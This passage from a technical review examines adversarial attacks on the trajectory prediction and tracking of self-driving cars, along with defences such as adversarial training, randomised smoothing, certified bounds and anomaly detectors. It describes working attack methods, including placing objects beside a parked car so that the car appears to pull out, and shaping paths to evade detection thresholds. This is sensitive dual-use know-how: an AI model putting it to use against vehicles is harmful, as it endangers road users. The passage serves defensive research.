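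Smoothing weakens abrupt attacks more than gradual ones. Suppose the software replaces each position with the average of that position and the two before it. If only the latest position is 0.3 m to the left, the average moves by 0.1 m, and the constant-velocity forecast ends 0.7 m off instead of 2.1 m. But if the car drifts left at a steady speed, averaging delays the drift without changing its speed, so the forecast still continues the drift.

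The two simulated attacks on the complete Apollo system, one using a false lane change and the other an ID transfer, succeeded despite these features. The pedestrians in the ID transfer walked at only 1 m/s, yet Apollo still forecast a path for the one who kept walking. Pedestrians also do not follow lanes, so lane information probably gives less protection against ID transfers.

### Making a parked car seem to pull out

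Lou and colleagues used a parked car, so their attack requires no accurate driving. The attacker places small objects near the car, and the victim's lidar records them together with it. The detector then returns a slightly shifted or turned box, and the tracker registers the changing box as movement. The predictor forecasts that the parked car will drive into the victim's path. The attack exploits the same sensitivity to recent positions as an adversarial trajectory, but it isn't one, because the parked car never moves.

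The researchers first measured this sensitivity by disturbing one of the five past states at a time. Without an attack, the forecast for the parked car was on average 6.3 m from the victim's planned path. Disturbing only the latest state reduced the distance to 2.7 m with Trajectron++ and 3.9 m with AgentFormer. Disturbing only the second-latest state reduced it to just 5.0 m with AgentFormer.

The attack therefore concentrates on one place on the road, called the attack point. When the victim gets there, its lidar sees the objects from the same angle whatever its speed. The earlier states still depend on speed, so the attack averages over a range of speeds $v$. It looks for the error $\delta$ in position and heading that minimises

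$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert \hat Y_v(\delta) - P_v \rVert + \min_{b \in C}\lVert \delta - b \rVert,$$

where $\hat Y_v$ is the forecast for the parked car, $P_v$ the victim's planned path, and $C$ a set of box errors that objects produced in earlier trials. The first term moves the forecast towards the victim. The second keeps the error close to one that real objects can cause. A matching step then selects the arrangement of objects whose effect is nearest to the chosen error.

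On 100 nuScenes scenes, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%. This rate counts cases in which the parked car's forecast path crossed the victim's planned path, not actual crashes. Preparing the attack required up to 2,000 queries to the victim's software. When the researchers prepared the attack on Trajectron++ and used it against AgentFormer, the rate was at most 31%.

In a separate analysis with up to 100 queries, Lou and colleagues classified more than half of the victim's 400 plans as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. They counted a plan as sudden braking if it fell more than 2 m short of the original one. If the plan covers three seconds, a steady deceleration of about 0.4 m/s² is enough to meet that threshold, and passengers would hardly notice it. The share of dangerous reactions may therefore be much smaller.

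### The test with a real car

Lou and colleagues also drove a test car with a roof-mounted lidar past a parked Tesla at about 5 or 10 km/h. The attack changed the planned path by more than 1 m on average in 18 of 20 drives. Objects in random positions did not do this in any of ten drives, which is good evidence that the computed positions mattered.

However, the researchers recorded each drive and ran the driving software on the data afterwards, so the test car did not react to the attack. The speeds were also very low. At 10 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² stops within 1.3 m, so the experiment provides little evidence about the danger of sudden braking in faster traffic.

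Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades once the victim passes the attack point. A car that brakes there may drive on normally a moment later, as the misleading state moves further back in the history.

The attack depends entirely on the self-driving system making a forecast for a parked car. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would make no such forecast, so the attack would not work against it. But the survey does not report running the attack on Apollo, and the outcome could depend on how fast the shifting box appears to move.

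False movement can also be detected when it is physically impossible. In many of the attacked scenes, the parked car's heading seemed to change faster than any car can turn. A check for such changes flagged 178 of 400 scenes. This check would be much less useful against a crafted path, because a real car has to drive that path, so its turns must be physically possible.

### Making the false forecast last

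In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues tried to keep the attack's effect from fading. Their method calculates a misleading error for each of five successive forecasts. It then searches for an arrangement of objects that produces the whole sequence, comparing the achieved errors with the desired ones in position, heading and overall shape.

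In tests of the method on 50 nuScenes scenes, the forecast at the attack point crossed the victim's planned path in 64% of cases, compared with 42% for the method of Lou and colleagues. Averaged over that moment and the three time steps before it, the rates were 53% and 26%. If the steps are half a second apart, the false forecast lasted about one and a half seconds, longer than a single frame but still short for a driving manoeuvre.

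The size of the improvement is uncertain. When Yu and colleagues changed only the number of particles in their search, the rate at the attack point varied between 44% and 68% with no clear trend. The new method's 22-point lead at that point is smaller than this 24-point range, although its lead across four steps is more convincing. Against AgentFormer, which neither attack was designed to target, the advantage disappeared, with a rate of 26% for the new method and 28% for the older one.

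The two groups also disagree about how closely the victim must follow the expected path. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the older attack stopped working when the victim was just 10 cm away from the attack point. The forecast was then farther from the victim's path than without any attack. But when Lou and colleagues moved their real car's path 1 m to the side, the attack still succeeded in 5 of 10 drives. The groups used different measures of success, and ten drives is a small sample, so it is unclear how far the victim can deviate from the expected path before the attack fails.

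### When the victim can react

In a closed-loop test, the victim's reactions change what happens next. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used such tests to re-examine attacks that hide stop signs from cameras. (They are a different group from the designers of AdvTraj and MoDitector.)

The researchers filmed signs printed with the attack patterns at distances of 4 to 45 m and measured how often the detectors found them. A simulated car then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), missing detections at the measured rates. The car used a Kalman filter to track the sign and Apollo's planner to decide when to stop. Averaged over all distances, the strongest attack hid the sign from the detector 71% of the time, but the car never drove past the stop line.

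The attacks worked mainly at distances where they did not affect whether the car could stop in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m, one detector under attack still found the sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker registered it early enough.

These attacks can be dangerous under other conditions. With different tracker settings and braking strengths, one of the original attacks made the car run the stop sign in 18% of runs on average. Attacks that hid pedestrians caused collisions in 47%. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the stop-sign attacks to work at the distances that matter, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. So an attack's failure in a closed-loop test is weak evidence that a better one would also fail.

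These results apply only partly to crafted paths. The tracker helped because it kept the sign in memory when the detector missed it, but a crafted path causes no missed detections, so this safeguard doesn't help against it. Tests of crafted paths can still measure success in the wrong place. A large average forecast error may not endanger the victim, because the error may point away from it or occur when it has plenty of time to correct its plan. The AdvDO tests also suggest that frequent replanning helps, since the victim had fewer collisions when it could replan every half second.

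The table compares how realistic the tests of misleading motion were.

| Test | Attacker | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 prediction attack | Edited recordings | Predictor only | Forecast off by more than half a lane width in 62% of attacks |
| 2022 attack on Apollo | Simulated car | Complete system that could react | Hard braking in one demonstration |
| AdvTraj with real people | Person imitating a pattern | Tracker, run on the recordings | ID transfer in 0–45% of attempts |
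| AdvTraj on Apollo | Simulated pedestrian | Complete system that could react | Emergency stop in one case |
| Acero | Simulated car | Complete system that could react | 341 violations in 7,000 tests |
| Lou and colleagues | Objects beside a parked car | Driving software, run on data from a real car | Changed plan in 18 of 20 drives |

None of these tests combines a real attacker with a real victim that is driving itself. Acero provides most of the closed-loop evidence, and the survey lists it among the attacks on prediction. But most of the manoeuvre types it found worked for reasons other than a wrong forecast, such as a blocked view.

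### Models that drive end to end

The survey excludes end-to-end models, which merge the separate modules into one. Openpilot reportedly works this way, and the violations Acero found in it suggest that merging the modules does not make a car safe against another driver's manoeuvres.

A path crafted to mislead a separate predictor may not mislead an end-to-end model. Such a model may never produce the forecast that the attack is meant to corrupt. It can also use visual information that a list of positions leaves out, such as whether a car is indicating. Researchers could test this in simulation by replaying crafted paths in front of an end-to-end model and comparing its reactions with those to random movements of the same size.

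### Crashes without an attacker

Self-driving cars have already crashed on public roads because they misjudged ordinary motion. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise, the taxi's software predicted that the rear section of the bus would follow the path it had calculated for the front section. When the rear section blocked the taxi's view of the front, the software kept relying on this prediction and the taxi braked too late. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles to update their software.

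In December 2023, two Waymo taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo concluded that this unusual orientation had caused its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly, and recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

These crashes show that a wrong forecast can get past the safeguards of a commercial system and cause a collision. The Waymo case also shows that cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake, so a path that misleads one car might mislead a whole fleet. But because both cases involved vehicles that move in unusual ways, they are weak evidence that a slight wobble by an ordinary car would have the same effect.

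A self-driving car can also lose track of an object's motion when it reclassifies the object, as in the fatal Uber crash. Zhang and colleagues caused a similar failure on a nuScenes recording by switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's original track. The new track was too short to forecast from, so the self-driving car temporarily had no forecast for a car right next to it.

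None of the studies discussed here reports the use of a crafted path against a self-driving car on a public road. Such an attack could be hard to recognise, because the recordings would show only a car drifting slightly in its lane and another braking for no obvious reason, and a careless driver could produce the same recordings. Investigators could replay the path through the victim's software to see whether it caused the braking, but this would not show whether the other driver meant to cause it.

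## Can prediction models be made to resist crafted paths?

Engineers can make a predictor harder to mislead by training it on altered paths, smoothing the paths it receives, or combining its forecasts for many slightly altered copies of the same path. These defences usually make its forecasts worse in ordinary traffic, which matters because a self-driving car encounters ordinary traffic on every trip and a crafted path rarely, if ever. A defence also has to work against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts the path to get around it.

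### Random changes and smoothing

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their crafted paths changed acceleration often, which is rare in normal driving, and tried two simple defences. Data augmentation adds random changes to half of the training paths, within the same physical limits as the attack, so that the predictor learns not to overreact to small irregularities. Smoothing replaces each position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

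$$s'_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1}).$$

The researchers tested both defences on Apolloscape against an attacker who included the smoothing in the gradient calculation. Training with both reduced the error under attack by 26% on average and raised the error without an attack by 11%. Augmentation worked best for Trajectron++, where it cut the error by 24% on its own. Smoothing worked best for FQA, which relies on the last two positions.

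Much of the attack's effect remained despite the defences. Without a defence, the three predictors had an average ADE of 1.9 m in normal traffic and 6.6 m under attack. If the percentages applied equally to these figures, the defences would raise the first to 2.1 m and lower the second to 4.9 m. In the false lane change, the planned braking fell from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking.

### Why smoothing only at run time is costly

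Smoothing the input of an existing predictor requires no retraining, but it reduced the error under attack by only 13% and raised the error without an attack by 28%. The predictor has learned the pattern of steady driving from raw positions, and smoothing changes that pattern.

The problem appears at the latest position, where the formula needs a next position that does not exist yet. One simple solution is to count the latest position twice. If a car drives steadily at 10 m/s and the positions are half a second apart, this moves its latest position back by 1.7 m. The last step shrinks from 5 m to 3.3 m, so the car seems to have slowed to 6.7 m/s. A predictor trained on raw paths may therefore forecast braking, but training on smoothed paths can teach it that this pattern means steady driving.

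When Zhang and colleagues smoothed only the paths that a detector had flagged as suspicious, prediction error rose by just 6% on normal paths and fell by 12% under attack.

### Training on attacks

Random changes are usually much less harmful than a computed attack. Adversarial training therefore attacks the predictor throughout its training and teaches it to forecast correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, Y\big).$$

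Here $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters, $X$ for the past path, $Y$ for the recorded future and $S$ for the changes the attacker may make. The inner search looks for the most harmful change $\delta$, and the outer one adjusts the predictor to reduce the resulting error.

Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it takes much more computation and because protection against one kind of attack may not extend to others. Each round of the inner search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so using the 100 rounds of their own attack would make training roughly a hundred times slower.

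Yulong Cao, who led the AdvDO study, also led the work on RobustTraj, a version of adversarial training that needs less computation. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which uses only two rounds of attack search per training step. A car usually has several plausible futures, such as turning or going straight, and predictors such as AgentFormer draw a random value to choose among them. The draw changes from round to round, which changes the gradient, so the search finds only weak attacks. RobustTraj therefore replaces the random draw with the mean of its distribution.

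A further difficulty is that the predictor may learn to ignore the past path altogether. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that completes handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. After training on adversarially altered quarters, it produced the same digit whichever quarter it received. To prevent this, RobustTraj minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(X+\delta, Y) + \mathcal{L}(X, Y) + \beta\,\lVert h(X+\delta) - h(X)\rVert,$$

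where $h$ is the predictor's internal summary of the past and $\beta$ is 0.1. The second term preserves accuracy on unaltered paths, and the third keeps the summary from changing much under attack. The method also adds realistic training paths generated with a bicycle model.

The table gives AgentFormer's ADE on nuScenes for the best of five forecasts, in normal traffic and under attack. Cao and colleagues also retested the earlier defences.

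| Defence | Attack limit 0.5 m, normal → attacked | Attack limit 1 m, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 → 5.09 | 1.86 → 8.57 |
| Smoothing at run time only | 2.40 → 4.43 | 2.41 → 7.44 |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.17 → 4.14 | 2.13 → 6.62 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 → 3.81 | 2.56 → 6.81 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 → 2.73 | 1.95 → 2.86 |

With the 0.5 m limit, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by 46% and raised the normal error by about 3%. With the 1 m limit, the figures were 67% and 5%. The retest also reproduced the earlier result for smoothing at run time, which cut the error under attack by 13% and raised the normal error by 29%.

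In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, most of the improvement under attack came from removing the random draw from the training attack. With the 1 m limit, this lowered the error under attack from 9.20 m to 4.35 m. The other additions lowered it only a little further, to 3.82 m, but they also reduced the normal error from 2.55 m to 2.11 m.

Cao and colleagues then connected AgentFormer to a planner and attacked a series of forecasts. The normally trained version led to 10 collisions and the RobustTraj version to none.

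The attack in these tests could shift positions freely within the limit, even if no car could drive the resulting path. This makes the test stricter, because the attack could choose undrivable paths as well as any drivable path within the limit. However, AdvDO's paths can stray further than 1 m, so they may fall outside the range that RobustTraj trained for.

### Teaching the predictor what a manoeuvre is

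In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022), Jiao, Liu and colleagues tried to extend the protection to attacks not used in training. Their method, SSAT, divides the predictor's internal description of a vehicle into three parts. The first represents whether the vehicle is going straight, left or right. The second represents its time headway, the time between the vehicle ahead passing a point and this vehicle reaching it. The third holds everything else.

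When the driver's intention or the headway is clear from a recording, SSAT also trains the predictor to keep these values correct under attack. It gives this training more weight when an attack changes the apparent direction, for example from straight to left.

The researchers applied SSAT to LaneGCN, a predictor that uses a lane map where one is available. The table gives the ADE in metres in normal traffic and under an attack designed to increase it by shifting positions up to 1 m.

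| Training | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | Apolloscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43 → 5.17 | 0.79 → 4.52 | 1.78 → 3.93 |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.67 → 3.79 | 1.06 → 3.67 | 1.87 → 3.68 |
| SSAT | 1.75 → 3.51 | 1.20 → 2.67 | 1.87 → 2.90 |
| SSAT with mixed-in normal paths | 1.64 → 3.73 | 1.07 → 3.33 | 1.86 → 3.17 |

Jiao and colleagues also attacked the sideways and lengthwise errors separately. They report that SSAT cut these errors under attack by 32% to 73%, although their figures for Apolloscape include a reduction of only 26%. Error on unaltered data rose by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2. RobustTraj's 3% to 5% loss in performance on such data is therefore not typical of adversarial training. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) also notes that training on attacks tends to reduce accuracy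 on unaltered data.

Protection against one type of attack does not always carry over well to another. Plain adversarial training on sideways attacks alone reduced the error from lengthwise attacks by 16%, and SSAT trained the same way reduced it by 33%. Training SSAT on lengthwise attacks cut the error from sideways attacks by 69%, slightly more than training on sideways attacks did.

### When a changed past means a changed future

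RobustTraj and SSAT treat the recorded future as the right answer even after the attack has altered the past. Jiao and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the changes are small. But if a car has drifted 30 cm to the left, its driver may be starting to change lanes. A predictor trained to ignore such drifts might recognise a real lane change too late.

The average error in normal traffic could hide this problem, since most cars are not changing lanes at any given moment. A better test would compare how early the predictor recognises real lane changes before and after adversarial training.

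Training a predictor on attacks that keep the original manoeuvre possible, such as the Delft attack by Schumann and colleagues, would teach it fewer false patterns but prepare it less well for an attacker who changes manoeuvre.

### Limits that no attack can exceed

Even after adversarial training, a better search might find a path that still misleads the predictor. Certified prediction instead provides a mathematical limit on how far any change to the past path, up to a certain size, can move the forecast. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues used randomised smoothing to calculate such limits for pedestrians. This method makes many copies of the past path, adds random noise to each, forecasts from all of them and takes the median for each coordinate.

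If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change $r$ has a total size of at most $R$, the median forecast $\tilde f$ satisfies

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X) \;\le\; \tilde f(X+r) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X).$$

Here $q_p(X)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall below, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $R = 0.1$ m and $\sigma = 0.2$ m, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the forecasts. The method works because noisy copies of the altered path look much like noisy copies of the original, so the alteration cannot move the median far from the middle of the ranked original forecasts. More noise brings the two percentiles closer together but makes the forecast less accurate.

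The limits form a box around each forecast position. They guarantee that the forecast cannot move outside this box, but the original forecast may still be wrong.

Randomised smoothing also does not stop a predictor from extrapolating recent motion. It leaves the constant-velocity forecaster unchanged, because random errors to the left and right cancel out. With weights of 7 and −6 on the last two positions, a change with a total size of 0.1 m can still move the endpoint by

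$$0.1 \times \sqrt{7^2+6^2} \approx 0.92\text{ m}.$$

What the method can reduce are erratic jumps in a neural network's forecasts when the input changes slightly.

Bahari and colleagues used 100 noisy copies and $R = 0.1$ m. Without an attack, the final displacement error (FDE) of the predictor EqMotion rose from 1.12 m to 1.14 m. Its guaranteed worst-case error averaged 2.07 m. D-Pool was less accurate, with an FDE of 1.23 m, but its worst case was slightly lower, at 2.00 m. Removing noise with a separate neural network before each forecast made EqMotion's box about a third smaller at the same accuracy. Computing time rose only from 0.07 to 0.10 seconds, since a graphics card can process the copies in parallel.

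The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) compares the guarantee with an attack on part of the data. The attack raised the FDE of the original EqMotion from 1.12 m to 1.73 m, while the smoothed version had a guaranteed worst case of 1.87 m. The comparison shows that the smoothed version's error has a known limit, but not that smoothing reduces the error.

The boxes are also large for crowded places. In 57% of the test cases, another pedestrian was inside EqMotion's box, while the forecast path collided with one in only 10.6%. A planner that avoided the whole box might often find no route.

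### Does the guarantee cover the attacks?

The 0.1 m radius is far too small to cover attacks that shift each position by 0.2 m to 1 m. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared shifts across the past path, which has nine positions in these tests. Within that limit, an attacker could shift one position by 0.1 m, or all nine by 0.033 m each. Shifting all nine by 0.2 m gives 0.6 m by the same measure, and shifting them by 1 m gives 3 m, so these attacks can be 6 to 30 times the guaranteed radius.

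Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certified larger changes, but for a different guarantee. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who designed the 2022 attack.) Their method sets a maximum acceptable error and checks how often forecasts from noisy copies stay within it. If statistical testing shows that at least a share $p$ of the copies pass, the certified radius is

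$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

In one pedestrian example with a maximum ADE of 2 m, TrajRS certified a radius of 0.73 m for Trajectron++ and another predictor, MID. If the change is spread evenly over eight past positions, each can move by 0.26 m. This covers an attack with a 0.2 m limit but not one with a 1 m limit. TrajRS could not certify any radius for AgentFormer or a fourth predictor, MemoNet, at the same maximum ADE.

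An average error of 2 m is a lot for a pedestrian near a kerb, since it can be the difference between the pavement and the road. The calculation also needs the pedestrian's true future path, so engineers can use it for testing but a car cannot use it while driving. The calculation took a million forecasts for a single past path.

TrajRS can reach radii of a little over 3 m when only the best of 20 forecasts has to be acceptable. That would cover shifts of 1 m at all eight positions. But a driving car cannot tell which of the 20 is best.

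### Randomised smoothing for vehicles

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tests the method on vehicles without calculating a guarantee. It adds the noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, then averages 20 forecasts. Adding the noise to the acceleration and steering makes impossible turns less likely. The table gives the ADE in metres for the lowest noise level, an attack limit of 1 m and predictors that were not retrained.

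| Predictor and recordings | Noise added to | Normal traffic, before → after smoothing | Under attack, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, simulated left turns | Acceleration and steering | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Acceleration and steering | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, simulated left turns | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 6.34 → 2.71 |

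Smoothing helped ADAPT without raising its normal error. It did almost nothing for Trajectron++ on left turns, while on roundabouts it more than halved that model's error under attack but nearly tripled its normal error. Retraining Trajectron++ with noise in acceleration and steering reduced its error under attack on roundabouts to 1.10 m, with a normal error of 0.38 m.

### Less sensitive predictors

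Engineers can also choose a predictor that is less sensitive to attacks. The models in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) had similarly low errors on unaltered data but differed in how sensitive they were. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues found that larger and more varied training datasets helped.

*Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) reports that restricting how much information a predictor takes from surrounding vehicles makes it less sensitive to random noise. This is only weak evidence that the restriction protects against crafted paths, which can cause large errors even in predictors that tolerate random noise well.

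### Which gains survive an informed attacker?

A defence can seem to work because it disrupts the attacker's search. Random noise carries this risk in particular because it changes the gradient at every step. An informed attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as Cao and colleagues did in their planner test. An attacker can also search without gradients, as in DTP-Attack by Li and colleagues.

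The vehicle tests of randomised smoothing may not have included an attacker who takes the smoothing into account. With the strongest position noise, ADAPT's error on left turns was 6.58 m without an attack and 5.72 m with one. The attack starts from the recorded path and is designed to increase the error, so an attack aimed effectively at the smoothed predictor should not have reduced the error. The search for an attack path may not have accounted for the smoothing, or the noise may have disrupted the search. ADAPT's gains from smoothing could therefore shrink against an attacker who accounts for it.

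The evidence for adversarial training is stronger because Jiao and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the predictor, and Cao and colleagues tested with a search ten times as long as the one in training. Both groups used projected gradient descent, though, so testing the trained predictors with DTP-Attack or AdvDO would show whether the protection extends to other kinds of search. Even in the existing tests, RobustTraj's error was 0.9 m higher under a 1 m attack than in normal traffic.

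The 26% reduction from augmentation and smoothing also held against an attacker who knew the defence, but both methods rely on crafted paths being jerky. An informed attacker can look for a smooth path instead, like the one that hid a real lane change despite these defences.

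## Can trackers be hardened, or crafted motion detected?

Even a robust predictor makes wrong forecasts if the tracker gives it a history that mixes two people's movements. Engineers can reduce these mix-ups by changing how the tracker compares detections with tracks. They can also add an alarm for suspicious movement, or check whether an object moves as its type normally does. Researchers have tested only some of these ideas, and mostly against attacks that falsify sensor data or detections.

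### Changing the matching cost

In an ID transfer, the two wrong matches together score better than the two correct ones, so a countermeasure has to raise the score of the correct matches or lower the score of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues discuss several ways to do this.

| Option | Effect on the matching cost | Drawback | Evidence against ID transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance matching | Adds a term to every match | A neural network has to process every box | Attack success halved when clothes differed |
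| Adaptive measurement noise | Mainly lowers the cost of matching the attacker with its own track | The filter follows faulty boxes more closely | StrongSORT resisted in real tests, but differs from other trackers in several ways |
| Non-linear motion model | Same as above | More computation, perhaps worse tracking in normal traffic | Proposed only |
| Depth from lidar or several cameras | Raises the cost of the wrong matches | Extra sensors and calibration | Proposed only |

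Appearance matching helps only if the two people look different. Suppose a tracker gives equal weight to box overlap and appearance, so that a match costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}e,$$

where $d$ is the overlap cost and $e$ the difference in appearance, from 0 to 1. In the earlier worked example, with the target predicted slightly too far back, the correct pairing cost 0.753 and the swapped one 0.515. Halving these gives 0.377 and 0.258, and the swapped pairing then gains $e$ because both of its matches are wrong. The labels stay in place if $e$ is more than about 0.12. If the two people wear the same uniform, $e$ is close to zero and the attack works as before.

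The tracker also has to store each person's appearance and update it as the person turns or the light changes. If the tracker updates this record while two people overlap in the image, it may store part of one person's appearance under the other's label. Wang and colleagues suspect that weaknesses in matching or updating explain why Deep OC-SORT still failed in more than 20% of real attempts when the two people wore different clothes.

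A tracker that relied almost entirely on appearance, as DeepSORT does, would take away the attacker's main means of influence. But even without an attack, DeepSORT confused the two people in 22.5% to 30% of the real recordings in which one wore black and the other white.

### Faster corrections and better motion models

StrongSORT uses the NSA Kalman filter, where NSA stands for "noise scale adaptive". A standard filter assumes a fixed level of measurement noise $R$. The NSA filter reduces it when the detector reports a high confidence score $c$:

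$$\tilde R = (1-c)\,R.$$

Suppose the filter's prediction is as uncertain as a normal measurement. A standard filter corrects half of the gap between the predicted and measured positions. With a confidence of 0.9, the NSA filter assumes a tenth of the usual measurement noise and corrects 91% of the gap. It also updates its velocity estimate faster, so its predictions adapt sooner when someone slows down.

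This cannot prevent the first error, because the filter makes its prediction before the new measurement arrives. But real people take longer than one frame to stop, which gives the filter time to adapt. Confidence tends to fall when one person partly hides another, so the filter may correct itself least when the two people are easiest to confuse.

In the real tests, the attack never succeeded against StrongSORT in five of six conditions, although with 40 attempts in each, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. Wang and colleagues credit the NSA filter and StrongSORT's smooth interpolation across short occlusions. But StrongSORT also compares appearance, and these features were not tested separately, so it is unclear which of them stopped the attack. Interpolation also needs a position from after the occlusion, so a self-driving car cannot use it while the person is still hidden.

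StrongSORT did not show the same resistance in simulation, where most computed paths succeeded. The real-world tests are therefore evidence that it resists people imitating a manoeuvre by eye, but not that it would resist a machine following a computed path. It was also the slowest of the six trackers, which matters because a car must react within a fraction of a second.

Trackers that follow ordinary pedestrians well can still be vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues list the trackers' MOT17 scores for IDF1, which measures how consistently a tracker identifies people, out of 100. Deep OC-SORT had the second-highest score, 80.6, behind StrongSORT's 82.3. Yet attacks on Deep OC-SORT succeeded in up to 45% of real attempts, the highest rate in the pedestrian tests of these six trackers.

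Wang and colleagues also suggest replacing the constant-velocity model with an extended Kalman filter or a particle filter. An extended Kalman filter can handle curved motion, but it still relies on a single motion model. If that model does not include sudden stops, the filter will mispredict them too. A particle filter tracks many possible states at once, so some can represent a person who keeps walking and others a person who stops.

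The tracker still has to turn those possibilities into a score for matching detections. Suppose half the particles represent a person who continues at 3 m/s and half represent one who stops. At ten frames a second, their average position in the next frame is 15 cm ahead. Using that average halves the error if the person stops, but creates a 15 cm error if the person continues, which people do far more often. A tracker could instead accept a detection that fits any of the possibilities, but then a nearby object's box is also more likely to fit.

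Wang and colleagues expect the same trade-off from tuning a tracker's settings to adversarial movement, which would cause more frequent ID switches in normal traffic. They leave measuring this to future work.

### Using depth to separate people

With depth from lidar or several cameras, the tracker can compare positions on the ground instead of in the image. This protects both people walking side by side and cars in adjacent lanes, because their boxes do not overlap when seen from above.

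People walking in single file are harder to separate. Suppose the attacker is directly behind the target, almost touching, and the filter again places the target a tenth of a box length too far back. Seen from above, the labels swap only if the filter places the attacker more than 0.9 box lengths too far ahead, or 45 cm for a half-metre box. In the earlier image example, where the boxes overlapped by more than two thirds of their length, 0.2 box lengths was enough, or 10 cm at the same scale. At ten frames a second, an attacker who stops from 3 m/s within one frame causes a 30 cm error, enough to swap the labels in the image but not in the view from above.

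Depth therefore makes the attack harder, but a longer occlusion could still produce the larger error. The depth measurement also has to be accurate to within a fraction of a person's width, which is difficult for a distant pedestrian who reflects only a few laser pulses. Depth does not help against a false lane change, where the tracker already follows the attacker correctly.

### An alarm for uneven acceleration

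Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors for paths crafted to mislead a predictor. The simpler one calculates the variance of a car's acceleration,

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the acceleration at each step and $\bar a$ the average. If $V$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the path.

A car that brakes steadily at 3 m/s² has zero variance because its acceleration does not change. If it alternates between speeding up and slowing down at 1 m/s², the variance is 1 m²/s⁴. The rule can flag this slight wobble but pass firm braking. A driver who cruises for the first half of the recorded period and then brakes at 3 m/s² produces a variance of 2.25 m²/s⁴, more than twice that of the wobble. Ordinary drivers often do this at junctions, so the rule will flag some of them.

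The other detector is a support-vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. This one uses the size and direction of the acceleration. The researchers trained it on normal paths and randomly changed paths, none of them from the attack tests. They used the same data to choose the threshold for the simple rule.

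The simple rule worked better. On three-second paths from Apolloscape, it flagged 88% of crafted paths and 27% of normal ones. It was about equally accurate for attacks on all three predictors, so one rule could cover all three.

Smoothing only the paths that the rule selected cut the error under attack by 12%, a small improvement but nearly as much as smoothing every path achieved. It raised the normal error by 6%, about a fifth of the increase from smoothing every path. That is roughly what one would expect, since the rule selected only 27% of normal paths.

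### Why most alarms would be false

The 88% detection rate says little about how far a car can trust an alarm. Suppose 1 path in 1,000 is crafted, which is probably far too high for real traffic. Out of 100,000 paths, 100 are crafted and the rule flags 88 of them. It also flags 27% of the 99,900 normal paths, or 26,973. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{88}{88+26{,}973} \approx 0.3\%.$$

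Only about 1 in 300 alarms is true. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the rule could flag at most about 0.09% of normal paths, roughly 1/300 of the share it flags now.

If ten ordinary vehicles surrounded a car, the detector would flag two or three of them on average. If the car braked or kept its distance each time, these false alarms would cause the disruption that the attacker wants. An alarm can therefore reasonably trigger only a response that does little harm when the alarm is false, such as smoothing.

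Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than it would if alarms were independent, because the same driver may set off the alarm repeatedly in stop-and-go traffic. With independent alarms, a normal path would set off three in a row only 2% of the time.

An attacker who knows the rule can also design the path to stay within its threshold. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a test of this case, so the 88% could be much lower against such an attacker.

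Such a rule may still limit the damage, because a path must be gentler to avoid the alarm. In the constant-velocity example, the limit on sideways jerk reduced the forecast error to 0.92 m. A detector that forced the attacker to halve the jerk would reduce the error to 0.46 m. A better test of a detector is therefore to search for the largest forecast error an unflagged path can cause, and compare it with the largest error possible without the detector.

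### Does it move like a car?

Other defences check whether different pieces of information about an object agree. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which compares an object's class with its movement. It is meant to detect attacks such as a pattern on the back of a car that makes a camera-based detector label the car as a person.

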